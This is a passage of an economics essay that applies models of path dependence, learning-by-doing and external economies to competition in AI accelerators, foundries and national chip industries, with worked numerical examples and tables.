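Liebowitz and Margolis accept that the first two degrees are common. Only the third would be a market failure, and they think it requires unlikely conditions. In one of Arthur's examples, the first adopter gets a payoff of 10 from A and 4 from B, but B becomes the better choice once more than thirty people will use it. If buyers know these figures and expect many adopters, they can choose B from the beginning. If nobody knows them, choosing A is an honest mistake. The third degree requires somebody to know that B is better and yet fail to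 profit from it.

The owner of B could make money by paying people to adopt it early. In the earlier example, where B is better but A is three adopters ahead, B's owner needs to win the next eight purchases to lock in the market. Even if all eight buyers lean towards A, discounts totalling about $32,000 would persuade them. That equals the average benefit of B to 13 later buyers, so the owner could recover the cost quickly in a large market. A's owner could offer discounts too, but B's owner can afford larger ones because B creates more value overall.

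The historical evidence partly supports Liebowitz and Margolis. In 1985 the economic historian Paul David used the QWERTY keyboard as an example of a market that settled on the wrong standard. Liebowitz and Margolis found the evidence for the rival Dvorak keyboard unreliable. They also point to home video recorders. Sony's Betamax had the American market almost to itself for nearly two years, but VHS began to outsell it within months of arriving in 1977. They attribute this to VHS's longer recording times, which buyers valued more than Betamax's smaller cassettes.

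An experiment by Tanjim Hossain and John Morgan supports the same conclusion. *More Evidence Against the QWERTY Effect* (Klein, 2009) reports that they had people choose repeatedly between competing platforms, and in sixty trials the group never got stuck on the worse one, even when it had a substantial head start. But people in a laboratory don't have years of tuned code to rewrite. The result probably applies more to a handful of hyperscalers, which can watch one another and change course, than to thousands of small users.

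### What David and Arthur replied

David (2000), in *Path dependence, its critics and the quest for ‘historical economics’*, answered that path dependence describes how a market reaches an outcome, not whether the outcome is good. Early events may decide which of two equally good standards wins. Evidence that QWERTY is a good keyboard therefore does not show that it would have become the standard under a different early history. Bozzo (2009) made much the same point about Liebowitz and Margolis's work.

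David also thought the third degree was too strict, because it counts an outcome as a failure only if the gain from leaving exceeds the whole cost of leaving. Suppose rewriting its software would cost the AI industry $10 billion and cheaper chips would then save it $9 billion. Staying is the right decision now, so the outcome isn't a failure by Liebowitz and Margolis's test. David would ask whether an earlier choice, such as a common programming standard for all chips, could have saved the industry the $9 billion without the $10 billion rewrite. If so, buyers are worse off because of past choices, even though switching now would add to their loss.

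Arthur cared more about bad outcomes than David did. In a 2012 comment quoted by *In the Church of Path Dependence* (2013), a blog post hostile to both, Arthur wrote that the correct question was whether markets "can lock in to inferior outcomes". This is a stronger claim than David's and harder to test for accelerators, because it would require knowing how good AMD's chips and software would be today if AMD had attracted Nvidia's early users. Testing David's claim requires only evidence that the early users affected which company leads.

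Both sides may be partly right about AI chips. Small users may face something close to Arthur's model, while large buyers and rival chip designers behave more as Liebowitz and Margolis expect. Which account matters more depends on how large switching costs are relative to what buyers spend.

### When porting pays for itself

Suppose it costs a laboratory $300 million to port its software to a rival chip, and the move cuts its compute bill by 20 percent. The smallest annual bill that makes the move worthwhile is:

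porting cost / (share of the bill saved × years allowed for payback)

For payback within one year, this is $300 million divided by 0.2, or $1.5 billion. If the laboratory can wait three years, it is $500 million, ignoring interest. The table shows how much the answer depends on size.

| Annual compute bill | Annual saving | Time to recover $300 million |
|---|---|---|
| $30 million | $6 million | 50 years |
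| $300 million | $60 million | 5 years |
| $1.5 billion | $300 million | 1 year |
| $17 billion (OpenAI's budget in 2025) | $3.4 billion | about 1 month |
| $50 billion (OpenAI's commitment for 2026) | $10 billion | 11 days |

These calculations understate the cost of switching to the rival's chips, since OpenAI could not replace all its chips at once and would probably have to maintain two versions of its software. If maintaining both cost $100 million a year, the one-year threshold would rise to $2 billion. Even so, software is a minor obstacle for the largest laboratories, which are more likely to have trouble getting enough of the rival's chips or leaving existing contracts.

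A small user can avoid the cost of porting software if another company pays it. A cloud company could port common software once and offer it to 100 customers that each spend $30 million a year. Together they would save $600 million a year, twice the assumed cost of the port. Liebowitz and Margolis expect this kind of coordination from an owner with something to gain. A shared port works best for standard models, since a customer with unusual code would still have to move its own kernels. Companies that only pay to use a finished model do not need to port anything, because the developer chooses the chips.

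Nvidia can also cut its price when a customer threatens to switch to other chips. Its gross margin is about 75 percent and would still be about 69 percent after a 20 percent price cut. A laboratory might therefore port some of its work, use that to negotiate a discount and keep buying mostly from Nvidia. Its purchases would look like those of a captive customer, although it could leave fairly easily. Small users can't make the same threat, so they are likely to pay more.

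AI could lower the threshold. The CMA expects AI coding agents to reduce the engineering effort of moving between clouds, "at least to a degree". Similar tools can write kernels, a task that suits automation because a program can check each new kernel's results against the original's and measure its speed. If porting cost $60 million instead of $300 million, the one-year threshold would fall from $1.5 billion to $300 million, and many more companies could consider moving.

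That fivefold saving is an assumption, and the CMA's forecast concerns cloud applications rather than chip code. Some faults in a training run appear only when thousands of chips work together, so a kernel that passes its own tests may still cause faults at that scale. Nvidia's engineers can use the same AI tools to improve CUDA, but a newcomer has more software left to write, so cheaper programming should help it more.

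### What buyers have done

The largest buyers already use alternatives to Nvidia. Google trains its Gemini models on TPUs, and Anthropic has trained its Claude models on TPUs, Amazon's Trainium chips and Nvidia's GPUs. Mint reports that Anthropic has lined up contracts worth tens of billions of dollars for chips from Google, Amazon and AMD, and that OpenAI is making similar moves. Google has also begun letting customers use TPUs outside its own cloud and data centres, so buyers no longer have to be Google cloud customers to get them.

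In July 2026 Amazon's chief executive said that its chip business would have annual revenue of more than $25 billion if it were a separate company, and that sales were growing by over 100 percent. That figure covers all of Amazon's chips, including ordinary server processors, not just Trainium. Broadcom, which helps Google, Meta and others design custom chips, expects to sell $56 billion of AI chips in 2026.

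Google's and Amazon's use of their own chips is weak evidence that other buyers would choose them, because the two companies avoid paying Nvidia's profit margin on every chip they replace. Outside customers are a better test, and the most important is Anthropic, a frontier developer. Google and Amazon are also investors in Anthropic, so its use of their chips is not a pure test of the chips themselves. Still, Anthropic could hardly have trained its main models on three kinds of chip if leaving CUDA were prohibitively expensive.

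Shortages may explain some of the rivals' growth. Mint reports that hyperscalers are adding data centres faster than chip supply can keep up, so some of them may be buying whatever they can get. They might return to Nvidia if its chips became plentiful, but by then they would have already paid to port their software. A laboratory whose software runs well on TPUs can compare prices each time it orders, so a temporary shortage could permanently weaken Nvidia's hold.

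### Losing share while selling more

A supplier can lose market share without losing customers. If it sells 65 of 100 chips one year and 120 of 200 the next, its share falls from 65 to 60 percent while its sales rise by 85 percent. Nvidia's position is similar. Google's large share of new computing power shows that Nvidia is not the only choice, but Nvidia's quarterly revenue more than doubled in the year to July 2026, rising by about $50 billion. AMD's data-centre revenue, which includes server processors, also more than doubled, but only to $6.7 billion.

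Nvidia's existing customers are buying more from it, which suggests that its software advantage is not collapsing. Hyperscalers, which have the best alternatives, are buying much more than a year ago, and purchases by smaller AI clouds and other businesses have grown faster still. This difference would be expected if large buyers find it easier to use other chips, though smaller AI clouds have also been growing quickly for other reasons, including Nvidia's financial support.

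These totals combine training with inference, which is usually easier to move to different chips. A developer can port one finished model, try it on a few new chips and compare the cost per answer. If the new chips perform poorly, it can send requests back to the old ones. A training run, however, ties up thousands of chips for weeks or months, and an unnoticed fault can waste much of the work.

Rival designers have therefore put much of their effort into inference. OpenAI and Amazon have made deals with Cerebras, whose very large chips give fast answers, and Google is releasing two versions of its TPU in 2026 so that one can focus on fast inference. But Nvidia is growing in inference too. Chen (2026), in *Nvidia reportedly tightens grip on AI inference market despite growing competition*, describes its dominance as spreading there from training, so a rival's inference sales are weak evidence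 of whether Nvidia is losing its hold on training.

The clearest evidence on training comes from Google and Anthropic, whose compute bills are far above the level at which porting saves more than it costs. This evidence does not apply to a university group that spends $1 million a year on compute. Cutting that bill by 20 percent would save $200,000, enough to hire perhaps one engineer, who might not finish fixing the kernels before the grant ran out.

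## When one firm pulls ahead and when it is caught

A manufacturer whose costs fall with experience may sell its first units at a loss, because producing them lowers the cost of later ones. Its rivals can do the same, so firms compete for early orders to reduce their future costs. Since the early 1980s, economists have studied whether the firm that wins those orders pulls further ahead or gets caught. That depends mostly on whether the follower stays in business, how much it learns from the leader, and who the customers are.

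### Why firms sell below cost

A firm deciding how low to bid for an order should look at more than what the order costs to make. Its effective cost is:

today's cost − (future profit if it wins the order − future profit if it loses)

The firm adds its usual markup to this figure instead of to today's cost, so its price can fall below what it is spending.

Michael Spence worked out a simple version of the rule in *The Learning Curve and Competition* (1981). Suppose a firm's first chip costs $100, each doubling of total output cuts the cost per chip by 20 percent, and the firm plans to make ten chips. If it makes one more chip today, it will make eleven in all, and its total cost will rise by the cost of the eleventh, about $46. If money later is worth as much as money now, the true cost of selling one more chip is therefore $46 from the first day.

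Spence also asked how many firms such a market would support if each learned only from its own output. Early entrants have lower costs, which discourages later firms from entering. This barrier is highest when learning is moderately fast, because slow learning gives early entrants little cost advantage and very fast learning lets a latecomer reach low costs after producing only a little.

Chipmakers probably follow the rule only in part. Siebert (2010), in *Learning-by-Doing and Cannibalization Effects at Multi-Vintage Firms*, notes that memory makers who factor in future cost savings may sell below current cost. But the average price of a 256-kilobit memory chip ranged from $196 to $1.27 over its life. A firm that priced on its final cost from the start would have charged much less than $196, unless the first buyers had few alternatives and it could charge them a large markup.

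### A contest for two orders

Suppose firms A and B sell identical clusters, and two customers will each order one, the second a year after the first. The first cluster would cost either firm $100 million to build. The firm that wins the first order can build the second for $70 million, while the other firm's cost stays at $100 million.

The winner of the first order can charge just under $100 million for the second and make $30 million. Winning the first order is therefore worth $30 million, and both firms will bid down to $70 million for it. Whoever wins loses $30 million on the first cluster and earns it back on the second. Neither firm makes a profit overall, and the first customer gets the whole benefit of learning. (At an interest rate of 10 percent, the later $30 million is worth only $27 million today, so the bids stop at about $73 million.)

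A small head start changes who wins. If A's first cluster would cost $90 million instead of $100 million, B would earn only $20 million on the second order after winning the first, so it would not bid below $80 million. A would bid as low as $60 million, so it would win at just under $80 million.

| Case | First price | Second price | Winner's total profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loser learns nothing | $70 million | $100 million | 0 |
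| Loser gets a third of the saving | $80 million | $90 million | 0 |
| Loser gets all of the saving | $100 million | $70 million | 0 |
| Loser leaves, and the second customer would pay up to $150 million | $20 million | $150 million | 0 |
| A starts $10 million cheaper, loser learns nothing | $80 million | $100 million | $20 million |

In the last row, A's cost advantage grows from $10 million to $30 million, but its profit is no higher than without learning, when it could have made $10 million on each order. Competition for the first order passes the savings on to the customer. A growing lead can therefore be worth less to the leader than it appears.

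Partha Dasgupta and Joseph Stiglitz concluded in *Learning-by-Doing, Market Structure and Industrial and Trade Policies* (1988) that a small initial advantage can grow until one firm has the whole market, especially if little of its learning reaches its rivals. This is more likely when the firms sell identical products, because the cheaper firm can then win every order, leaving its rivals without the experience they need to catch up.

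### When a lead grows and then shrinks

In *The Learning Curve, Market Dominance, and Predatory Pricing* (1994), Luis Cabral and Michael Riordan model a market in which the follower has a better chance. Two firms sell somewhat different products to a long series of customers, who each buy once. Customers' tastes differ, so some will choose the follower even if it charges more. Learning also stops after a certain number of sales, so a follower that keeps selling eventually reaches the leader's cost.

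Cabral and Riordan found that if firms care very little about future profits, or care about them almost as much as present ones, the leader is more likely than the follower to win the next sale, and its chances improve as its lead grows. In between, they found cases where neither result holds, because the follower can have more to gain from the next sale and may cut its price further.

Sweeting, Jia and colleagues computed prices for a later version of this model in *Dynamic Price Competition, Learning-by-Doing, and Strategic Buyers* (2022). A firm with no sales has a unit cost of 10, and each doubling of experience cuts it by 25 percent until it reaches 3.25. The table shows an equilibrium in which neither firm ever leaves the market. The last column follows from the prices and the model's formula for customers' choices.

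| Leader's and follower's past sales | Unit costs | Prices | Leader's chance of the next sale |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | 10.00 and 10.00 | 5.05 and 5.05 | 50% |
| 1 and 0 | 7.50 and 10.00 | 5.34 and 6.29 | 72% |
| 3 and 0 | 5.63 and 10.00 | 5.51 and 6.82 | 79% |
| 9 and 0 | 3.85 and 10.00 | 5.59 and 7.12 | 82% |
| 9 and 1 | 3.85 and 7.50 | 5.44 and 6.28 | 70% |
| 29 and 29 | 3.25 and 3.25 | 5.24 and 5.24 | 50% |

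Both firms start by selling at about half their cost. The leader becomes more likely to win each sale as it gets further ahead, but the follower still wins roughly one sale in five, and a single win raises its chance of winning the next from 18 to 30 percent. Eventually both firms reach the lowest cost and split the market. An early observer would see the lead growing with every sale and might wrongly conclude that it was permanent.

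The result can be very different if the follower can leave. With the same costs and customers, Sweeting and colleagues found two more equilibria. In the harsher one, each firm starts with a price of −34.78, so it would pay the first customer to take its product. The firm that loses that sale then has a 22 percent chance of leaving in each period until it makes a sale. The market becomes a permanent monopoly about nine times in ten, and the price settles at 8.54 instead of 5.24. In the milder equilibrium, a permanent monopoly emerges about 15 percent of the time.

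These outcomes differ only in what the firms expect. A follower that expects very low prices has little reason to stay, and a leader that expects its rival to leave has good reason to keep prices low for now.

### Firms that forget

Experience can also fade when engineers leave or a production line stands idle. Economists call this organisational forgetting. David Besanko, Ulrich Doraszelski, Yaroslav Kryukov and Mark Satterthwaite added it to the model in *Learning-by-Doing, Organizational Forgetting, and Industry Dynamics* (2010). In each period, a firm with e units of know-how loses one of them with probability:

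1 − (1 − δ)ᵉ

A firm with more know-how is more likely to lose some. If δ is 0.03, the chance is 14 percent for a firm with 5 units and 46 percent for one with 20.

Forgetting can prevent two firms from both staying efficient, even though it might seem to help the follower because the leader has more to forget. Suppose they split sales equally, so that each gains a unit of know-how every second period on average. If δ is 0.03, a firm loses know-how that fast only once it has about 23 units. The model's learning curve ends at 15, so both firms can reach the lowest cost and stay there. If δ is 0.1, gains and losses balance at six or seven units, where unit cost is about 4.6 on the cost curve used above. A firm that made every sale would keep gaining know-how and get its cost down to 3.25.

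Besanko and colleagues found that the same costs, demand and rate of forgetting can produce either an even market or a lopsided one. In some equilibria, the firms charge similar prices and stay roughly even. In others, both expect a price war whenever they become evenly matched. The follower settles for a small share because catching up would start one, and the leader keeps its advantage while rarely having to fight one.

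This result requires forgetting, at least when firms cannot leave the market. Deng, Jia and colleagues (2026) proved in *Dynamic Seller Competition When Buyers Have Bargaining Power* that without forgetting, the same model has only one symmetric equilibrium. With forgetting, a firm that has fallen behind can lose know-how it had already gained, so expectations about who will win future sales matter much more.

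How much chipmakers forget is uncertain. Deng and colleagues cite an estimate by the economist Lanier Benkard that aircraft makers lose 4 percent of their know-how each month, or almost 40 percent a year. Siebert argues that forgetting matters less in capital-intensive industries such as chips, where much of the improvement is in the manufacturing process rather than workers' skills. That is plausible, but Siebert's study did not measure forgetting separately.

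### How followers catch up

Spillovers reduce both the leader's advantage and the incentive to compete for it. In the two-order example, if the loser gets a third of the saving, its cost on the second order is $90 million instead of $100 million. Both firms then bid $80 million for the first order instead of $70 million. Spillovers therefore raise early prices and lower later ones.

Goldberg and colleagues suggest that much of what foundries learn from foundries in other countries comes through shared customers and suppliers. A chip designer that orders from foundries in two countries takes what it learned at one to the other. The leader can limit this somewhat by refusing to license its technology or share it in joint research. A follower that caught up partly through spillovers may therefore find the next step harder if the leader shares less.

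A new generation of products gives the follower another chance, and the leader may be slow to release its own. Kenneth Arrow pointed out in 1962 that a monopolist gains less from an invention than a newcomer does, because the monopolist already has profits to lose. Suppose an old chip earns its maker $6 billion a year and a new one would earn $8 billion while ending sales of the old. The maker would gain $2 billion by launching it, but a newcomer would gain $8 billion. If a newcomer is about to launch a similar chip that would cut the maker's profit to $1 billion, the maker gains $7 billion by launching first. A leader is therefore most likely to delay when it thinks nobody else is close to launching a rival product.

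Memory makers faced a version of this problem. Siebert found that they considered how selling more of one generation would reduce demand for their others. All the firms that made 256-kilobit chips also made the generation before or after, so each had some reason to limit production of a new chip, even though producing more would have lowered the cost of making it. This is evidence that the firms limited output, but it does not show that they launched new chips late.

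Some firms are more likely to succeed than others even when all of them start afresh. Siebert and Zulehner (2009), in *The impact of market demand and innovation on market structure*, modelled memory chip makers that begin each generation with no experience of it. Differences in productivity explained which firms stayed in the market better than their order of entry did. Good engineering and management can therefore outweigh an early start, but they can also keep the same firm ahead for several generations.

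New generations of memory chips also became more expensive to enter. Siebert and Zulehner report that the cost of a memory plant rose from about $500 million in 1985 to about $5 billion in 2007. The number of producers grew until the 4-megabit generation of the mid-1990s and then shrank, which they attribute to investment costs rising faster than demand.

### Buyers who keep a second supplier

A customer that buys repeatedly has a reason to keep the follower in business. Suppose the follower's product costs $30 million more on the next order. If the follower loses that order, it will leave the market, and the leader will then charge $30 million more on each of the following eight orders. Choosing the follower therefore saves the buyers of those eight orders a total of $240 million. A customer that expects to place 10 percent of them would save $24 million, so paying the extra $30 million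 is not worthwhile. A customer that expects to place 15 percent would save $36 million and should pay it, assuming that the leader does not respond with a discount.

In 2002, Tracy Lewis and Huseyin Yildirim analysed the extreme case of a single permanent buyer. In their model, the buyer spreads its orders between two suppliers to keep them competing, even though this raises the prices it pays. Sweeting and colleagues studied intermediate cases by varying the share of future benefits that each buyer expects to receive.

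In the harsher monopoly-prone equilibrium, a follower two sales behind has less than a 3 percent chance of winning the next sale when customers ignore the future. If each customer expects to receive 10 percent of future benefits and prices stay the same, the chance rises to 31 percent. The prospect of more sales gives the follower a reason to stay, and after one sale it never wants to leave. Once each customer's share exceeds 14.2 percent, which corresponds to about seven equal buyers, both monopoly-prone equilibria disappear and the only remaining equilibrium has two permanent competitors.

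The threshold depends on several assumptions. If the two products are closer substitutes, each buyer may need to receive half of the future benefits before the monopoly-prone equilibria disappear. If learning is slower than about 20 percent per doubling, the main version of the model has no such equilibria, even when buyers ignore the future. Measured learning rates for chips are close to that boundary, so a modest measurement error could change which result applies.

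Small customers also weaken the effect. When Sweeting and colleagues combined four large repeat buyers with others who bought only once, monopoly remained possible until the large buyers made about 79 percent of purchases. Even a single permanent buyer may fail to protect the follower if that buyer cares much less about the future than the sellers do, because the leader often offers the lower price now.

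Customers do not necessarily gain by protecting competition. If whichever firm falls behind can count on their support, neither firm has to compete as hard for the first orders, so early prices rise. In some cases buyers would be better off overall with intense early competition and a likely monopoly afterwards. Sweeting and colleagues therefore give more reason to expect a second supplier to survive than to expect low prices.

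Buyers with bargaining power can strengthen the leader. Deng and colleagues let customers negotiate prices with both sellers, and found that negotiation cuts the low-cost seller's markup more than its rival's. In a single sale under their pricing formula, a leader with an effective cost 2 lower than its rival's wins about 65 percent of the time if sellers set prices, and 88 percent if buyers can push both prices down to effective cost. The leader then expects to stay ahead longer, which can make it more eager to win the next sale.

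This seems to conflict with another result from Sweeting and colleagues, who found that if a monopolist has to split the gains from trade equally with its customers, each buyer needs only 8 percent of future benefits to rule out monopoly. The results differ because Sweeting and colleagues' model allows negotiation only after a firm has become a monopolist, which makes monopoly less attractive, while in Deng and colleagues' model negotiation affects every sale but no firm can leave. Large customers may therefore help keep a second supplier in the market but leave it with a smaller share.

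### How well the models fit chips and clouds

Foundries fit the learning assumptions best. Their costs fall with experience, some of that experience spills over to rivals, and followers do give up, as GlobalFoundries did when it stopped developing its 7-nanometre process in 2018. TSMC's low initial margins on new processes are consistent with selling cheaply to gain experience, though high depreciation would have the same effect.

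The result on large buyers fits foundries less well. In the model, one sale makes a follower safe, but a real foundry has to fill a whole plant. Foundry customers also compete with one another, which is not part of the model. If Nvidia paid extra to support a second leading-edge foundry, AMD could use that foundry without sharing the cost. Nvidia would still gain some protection against a shortage or price increase at TSMC, but it would probably spend less on a second foundry than would be best for the chip industry as a whole.

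Chip designers are almost the reverse case. Learning creates little difference in their production costs, because most of them share TSMC's experience, but their customers are large and buy every year. Over 2024 and 2025, the five biggest American hyperscalers each bought, on average, about 14 percent of new AI computing power. That share is close to Sweeting and colleagues' threshold for equal buyers, and a little below what they found necessary when some customers ignore the future. The comparison is rough, since they did not fit their model to chips, but it suggests that the hyperscalers have an interest in keeping alternatives to Nvidia available.

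The models leave out that Google and Amazon can also support those alternatives by paying for chip development with money from their other businesses. A few bad years would not force them out of the market, though they might force out a start-up that sells only accelerators. The equilibrium in which no firm exits is therefore a better guide to Nvidia's competition with these companies than the harsher equilibria in which firms exit.

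Long contracts could weaken this protection. Sweeting and colleagues assume that each sale is separate, and they call contracts an important next step for research. Philippe Aghion and Patrick Bolton showed in 1987 that an established seller can use contracts to discourage entry. If Nvidia promised a few hyperscalers low prices for several years, those hyperscalers would have less to fear from a monopoly, and rival designers would have fewer orders to compete for. Smaller customers would bear most of the cost of a monopoly.

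Cloud companies fit the learning models worst, because nobody has measured how much their costs fall with experience, and their ability to raise money probably matters more. Their largest customers behave like the strategic buyers in the theory, since OpenAI and Anthropic each rent from several companies. However, long contracts limit how often a smaller cloud company can compete for these customers' orders.

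## When history decides which country leads

Chip plants in Taiwan share a pool of trained engineers and the repair crews that toolmakers keep nearby. Such shared benefits, called external economies, belong to a place rather than a firm, and they can keep an industry in one country even when another could do the work more cheaply. The American economist Frank Graham argued in 1923 that this could leave some countries worse off than they would be without trade, and economists still disagree about how often that happens. In this section, the leading country is the one where the plants are located, even if foreigners own them or design the chips.

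### How a costlier country can keep an industry

Suppose plants in country A make a chip for $80. Country B has no chip industry, so the first plant there would have to bring in its own engineers and suppliers, and each chip would cost $100. If the whole industry were in B, the cost would fall to $70. Buyers would then save $10 a chip, but the first plant to move would lose $20 on every chip it sold at A's price. No plant moves, and A keeps the industry because it started there. If it had started in B, it would have stayed there, because A could not match $70.

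Whether A keeps its lead depends on B's starting cost, not on the cost B could eventually reach. If B's first plant could make chips for $75, it would undercut A from the first day and others would follow.

Grossman and Rossi-Hansberg (2010) set out this standard model in *External Economies and International Trade Redux* before criticising it. In the model, each firm is so small that it takes the size of its country's industry as given. In the extreme version, a country without the industry has zero productivity in it, so either country can hold the industry whatever their other costs. However, a small country may have too few workers to supply the whole world, and its price may then stay high enough for firms in a larger country to enter. Taiwan's population of about 23 million has not prevented it from leading in advanced chipmaking.

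B's government may want to intervene. If sales to B's own buyers would bring the cost down to $78, B could close its market to imports, let its plants grow, and then reopen and undercut A. If those sales would bring it down only to $85, B's buyers would pay $5 more than A charges, and the plants would still need help to export. A subsidy could also work. It would have to cover $20 a chip at first but could end once B's cost fell below $80.

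Which industry a country gets also matters. *Grounded by Gravity* (2023) finds that external economies reduce a country's gains from trade unless it specialises in industries where those economies are strong. A government could therefore have a reason to want chip plants in particular. Whether it would get them at a reasonable price has to be judged from the record of actual subsidies.

### How learning widens the gap

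In this example, costs depend on the size of the industry today. Krugman (1987), in *The narrow moving band, the Dutch disease, and the competitive consequences*, made them depend on everything the industry had ever produced. A country's productivity in an industry is its accumulated experience raised to a power, e:

productivity = K^e

Each country learns fully from its own output and partly from the other's:

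K at home = past home output + d × past foreign output

K abroad = past foreign output + d × past home output

Suppose both countries begin with an experience of 1 million units and home then makes everything. After another Q million units, home has 1 + Q and the foreign country has 1 + dQ. As with a leading firm and its follower, the ratio between them rises towards 1/d but never passes it. Home's productivity lead therefore approaches:

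(1/d)^e

The table uses d = 1/3 and e = 0.32, which corresponds to a learning rate of about 20 percent.

| Home output since the start (millions) | Home experience (millions) | Foreign experience (millions) | Home's productivity lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 2 | 1.33 | 14% |
| 3 | 4 | 2 | 25% |
| 9 | 10 | 4 | 34% |
| No limit | | | 42% |

Specialisation reinforces itself, because the country that makes the chips gets better at making them. Grossman and Helpman (1994), in *Technology and Trade*, describe how this works with many industries. Each country starts by making the goods in which it has a relative advantage and learns only in those, so after a few years its advantage in them has grown. The initial pattern of trade becomes permanent, even if it arose from small differences in early experience.

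A country's productivity lead is limited, so it can still lose the industry if its costs rise too far. With a lead of 42 percent, the home country keeps the industry until its input costs are about 42 percent higher than its rival's. Its local costs could rise further, because equipment such as lithography machines costs much the same in any country. If such equipment made up half of all input costs, wages, buildings and electricity would have to cost about 84 percent more at home to cancel the lead.

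These figures illustrate chip manufacture and should not be applied to data centres. They are rough even for chips. The ceiling is 67 percent if d is 0.2 and 34 percent if d is 0.4. If producers learn as much from foreign output as from home output, d is 1 and the lead disappears. Grossman and Helpman point out that learning then has no effect on which country is better at what.

The national model has a more basic problem, because Irwin and Klenow found that memory chip makers learned about as much from foreign rivals as from domestic ones. In that case, a country with five firms has five separate stocks of knowledge rather than a shared one that foreigners lack. The national model suits Taiwan mainly because a single firm, TSMC, accounts for so much of the country's leading-edge output. Taiwan's lead could therefore move abroad with TSMC.

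### Temporary shocks and small steps

In a model like this, a temporary event can have permanent effects. Suppose home is in the table's fourth row, with 10 million units of experience against 4 million, and its currency rises by 40 percent. That outweighs its 34 percent lead in productivity, so production moves abroad. The foreign country now learns from every unit it makes, while home learns a third as much. If the world buys 1 million units a year, the two countries have equal experience after nine years, at 13 million each. The industry returns home if the currency falls back before then, but otherwise stays abroad. At 3 million units a year, the two countries would have equal experience after three years.

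The strong dollar of the 1980s was a natural test of this kind of argument. In *Long-Run Effects of the Strong Dollar*, Krugman (1988) calculated that between 1981 and 1986 the dollar was on average 31 percent above the level at which America's net foreign investment position would have been stable. He then looked for lasting damage. Keeping the added foreign debt stable would cost about a quarter of 1 percent of national income a year. He found surprisingly little evidence that capital had left the industries that competed with imports, and no solid evidence that American firms had lost customers whom a cheaper dollar would not win back.

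This finding is evidence against lock-in as a general rule for whole economies, but it is weaker evidence against lock-in for chips, since national totals could easily hide one industry with steep learning. The study also appeared only a few years after the dollar's peak and was not designed to measure learning.

A country can also change the pattern of trade in small steps. In Krugman's 1987 model, as Grossman and Helpman explain it, a country can subsidise the few goods in which it is almost competitive until it has enough experience to produce them without subsidies, then move on to the next few. This is the "narrow moving band" of his title. Suppose B's costs are 5 percent above A's for one kind of chip, 15 percent for a second and 40 percent for a third. B would start with the first. Each success increases demand for B's workers and raises their wages, which makes each further step more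 expensive, until the next good is no longer worth capturing. A country entering the chip industry would therefore start with older chips and leave the leading edge for last.

Experience with one good may also lower the cost of related goods. The British economist Michael Posner suggested in 1961 that clusters of industries could migrate together for this reason. Grossman and Helpman describe a case with two clusters of two goods each. At first each country makes one good from each cluster. Each then learns faster in the cluster where it makes more, until it makes both goods in one cluster and neither in the other. Leading-edge fabrication and advanced packaging look like such a pair, though TSMC dominates both, and a firm may combine two activities for reasons unrelated to how knowledge spreads within a country.

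Young (1991), in *Learning by Doing and the Dynamic Effects of International Trade*, assumed that producers can learn only a limited amount from making each good, and that what they learn from one good helps them make related goods. Under these assumptions, the pattern of trade keeps changing as producers drop old goods for more advanced ones.

This is closer to the chip industry, where yields cannot rise above 100 percent, but catching up is still not easy. Under free trade, the less advanced country specialises in goods with little left to learn, so it progresses no faster than it would have alone and often more slowly. By this reasoning, a country could become very good at making ten-year-old chips without getting much closer to making the newest ones. Young found that the less advanced country catches up only if the initial gap is fairly small and its population is many times larger.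 Its consumers may still be better off, because progress abroad makes their imports cheaper.

### When expectations can override history

Nobody in these models looks far ahead. In *History versus Expectations* (1991), Krugman asked what happens if people choose based on where they expect everyone else to go. In his model, workers choose between two industries, but plants choosing between two countries face the same problem.

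Suppose countries A and B share an industry of 100 plants, and a plant earns the same in either country when each has 50. A plant in B earns $10 million a year more than a plant in A for each plant B has above 50, and $10 million less for each plant below 50. Moving gets more expensive when many plants move at once, because builders and toolmakers are scarce. A plant pays $500 million to move if it is the only one moving that year, and $1 billion if two move.

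If B has 40 percent of the industry, a plant there earns $100 million a year less than one in A. If all plant owners expect B to shrink, they don't move there, and B does shrink. But if they all expect B to end up with the whole industry, each expects a plant there to eventually earn $500 million a year more than one in A. That may justify some early losses and the cost of moving, in which case enough owners move to make this forecast come true too.

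Krugman found that beliefs can decide the outcome only if:

r² < 4βγ

Here r is the discount rate, the yearly percentage by which firms mark down future money. β is the strength of the external economies, the amount by which B's yearly advantage changes as its share of the industry goes from zero to 100 percent. In the example, that advantage goes from −$500 million to +$500 million, so β is $1 billion. γ is the speed of adjustment, the share of the industry that moves in a year when each mover pays $1 billion, which is 0.02. At a discount rate of 10 percent, r² is 0.01, which is less than the 0.08 for 4βγ, so beliefs can matter.

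Expectations matter only if B starts with a large enough share. The table gives the range of starting shares from which either country could end up with the whole industry. Outside that range, the country that starts ahead ends up with it, whatever anyone expects.

| Case | Starting shares for B at which beliefs decide |
|---|---|
| As in the example, 10% discount rate | 35% to 65% |
| Moving costs a quarter as much | 22% to 78% |
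| External economies half as strong | 42% to 58% |
| 20% discount rate | 48% to 52% |
| 30% discount rate | None |

The ranges use a correction that Kyoji Fukao and Roland Bénabou published in 1993. They noticed that the last plants to move would do better to wait until the rush was over, when moving costs almost nothing. The rush must therefore slow before it ends, which makes the ranges narrower than in Krugman's original solution but leaves his condition unchanged.

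Beliefs matter more when external economies are strong and firms can move cheaply and quickly, because the benefits of joining the others are large and arrive soon. They matter less when firms are impatient, since impatient firms care mostly about where the industry is now. B needs about 24 years to take the whole industry if it starts at 35 percent in the first case, and about 11 years if it starts at 22 percent in the second. Firms would have to keep believing in B through several changes of government.

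A government that announces a national build-out of chip plants or data centres is partly trying to change these beliefs. An announcement alone would do little for a country that starts with 5 percent of an industry, because that share is outside the range in every row. It could do more for a country with a third or a half. Even then, a firm has to believe the government and also believe that other firms do. Signed orders and sites with a power connection are more persuasive than a target for 2035, and they also raise the country's actual share.

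An announcement is unlikely to change which country leads in either chip plants or clusters. The external economies around a leading-edge plant are probably strong, but a new process takes years to reach high volume. A cluster takes much less time, but its owner gains little from having other clusters nearby. Those clusters may even compete with it for a grid connection, in which case β is negative and owners have a reason to spread out.

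The people who know how to use the hardware may be easier to attract. In *AI and International Trade*, Goldfarb and Trefler (2017) note that AI companies often open offices where leading researchers already live. DeepMind chose Edmonton for its first office outside Britain because Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, lived there. But Goldfarb and Trefler warn that policies to create industrial clusters have failed more often than succeeded, and that the case for them depends heavily on whether knowledge stays local. In AI, much of it spreads abroad within days through published papers.

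### How one large firm can break the lock

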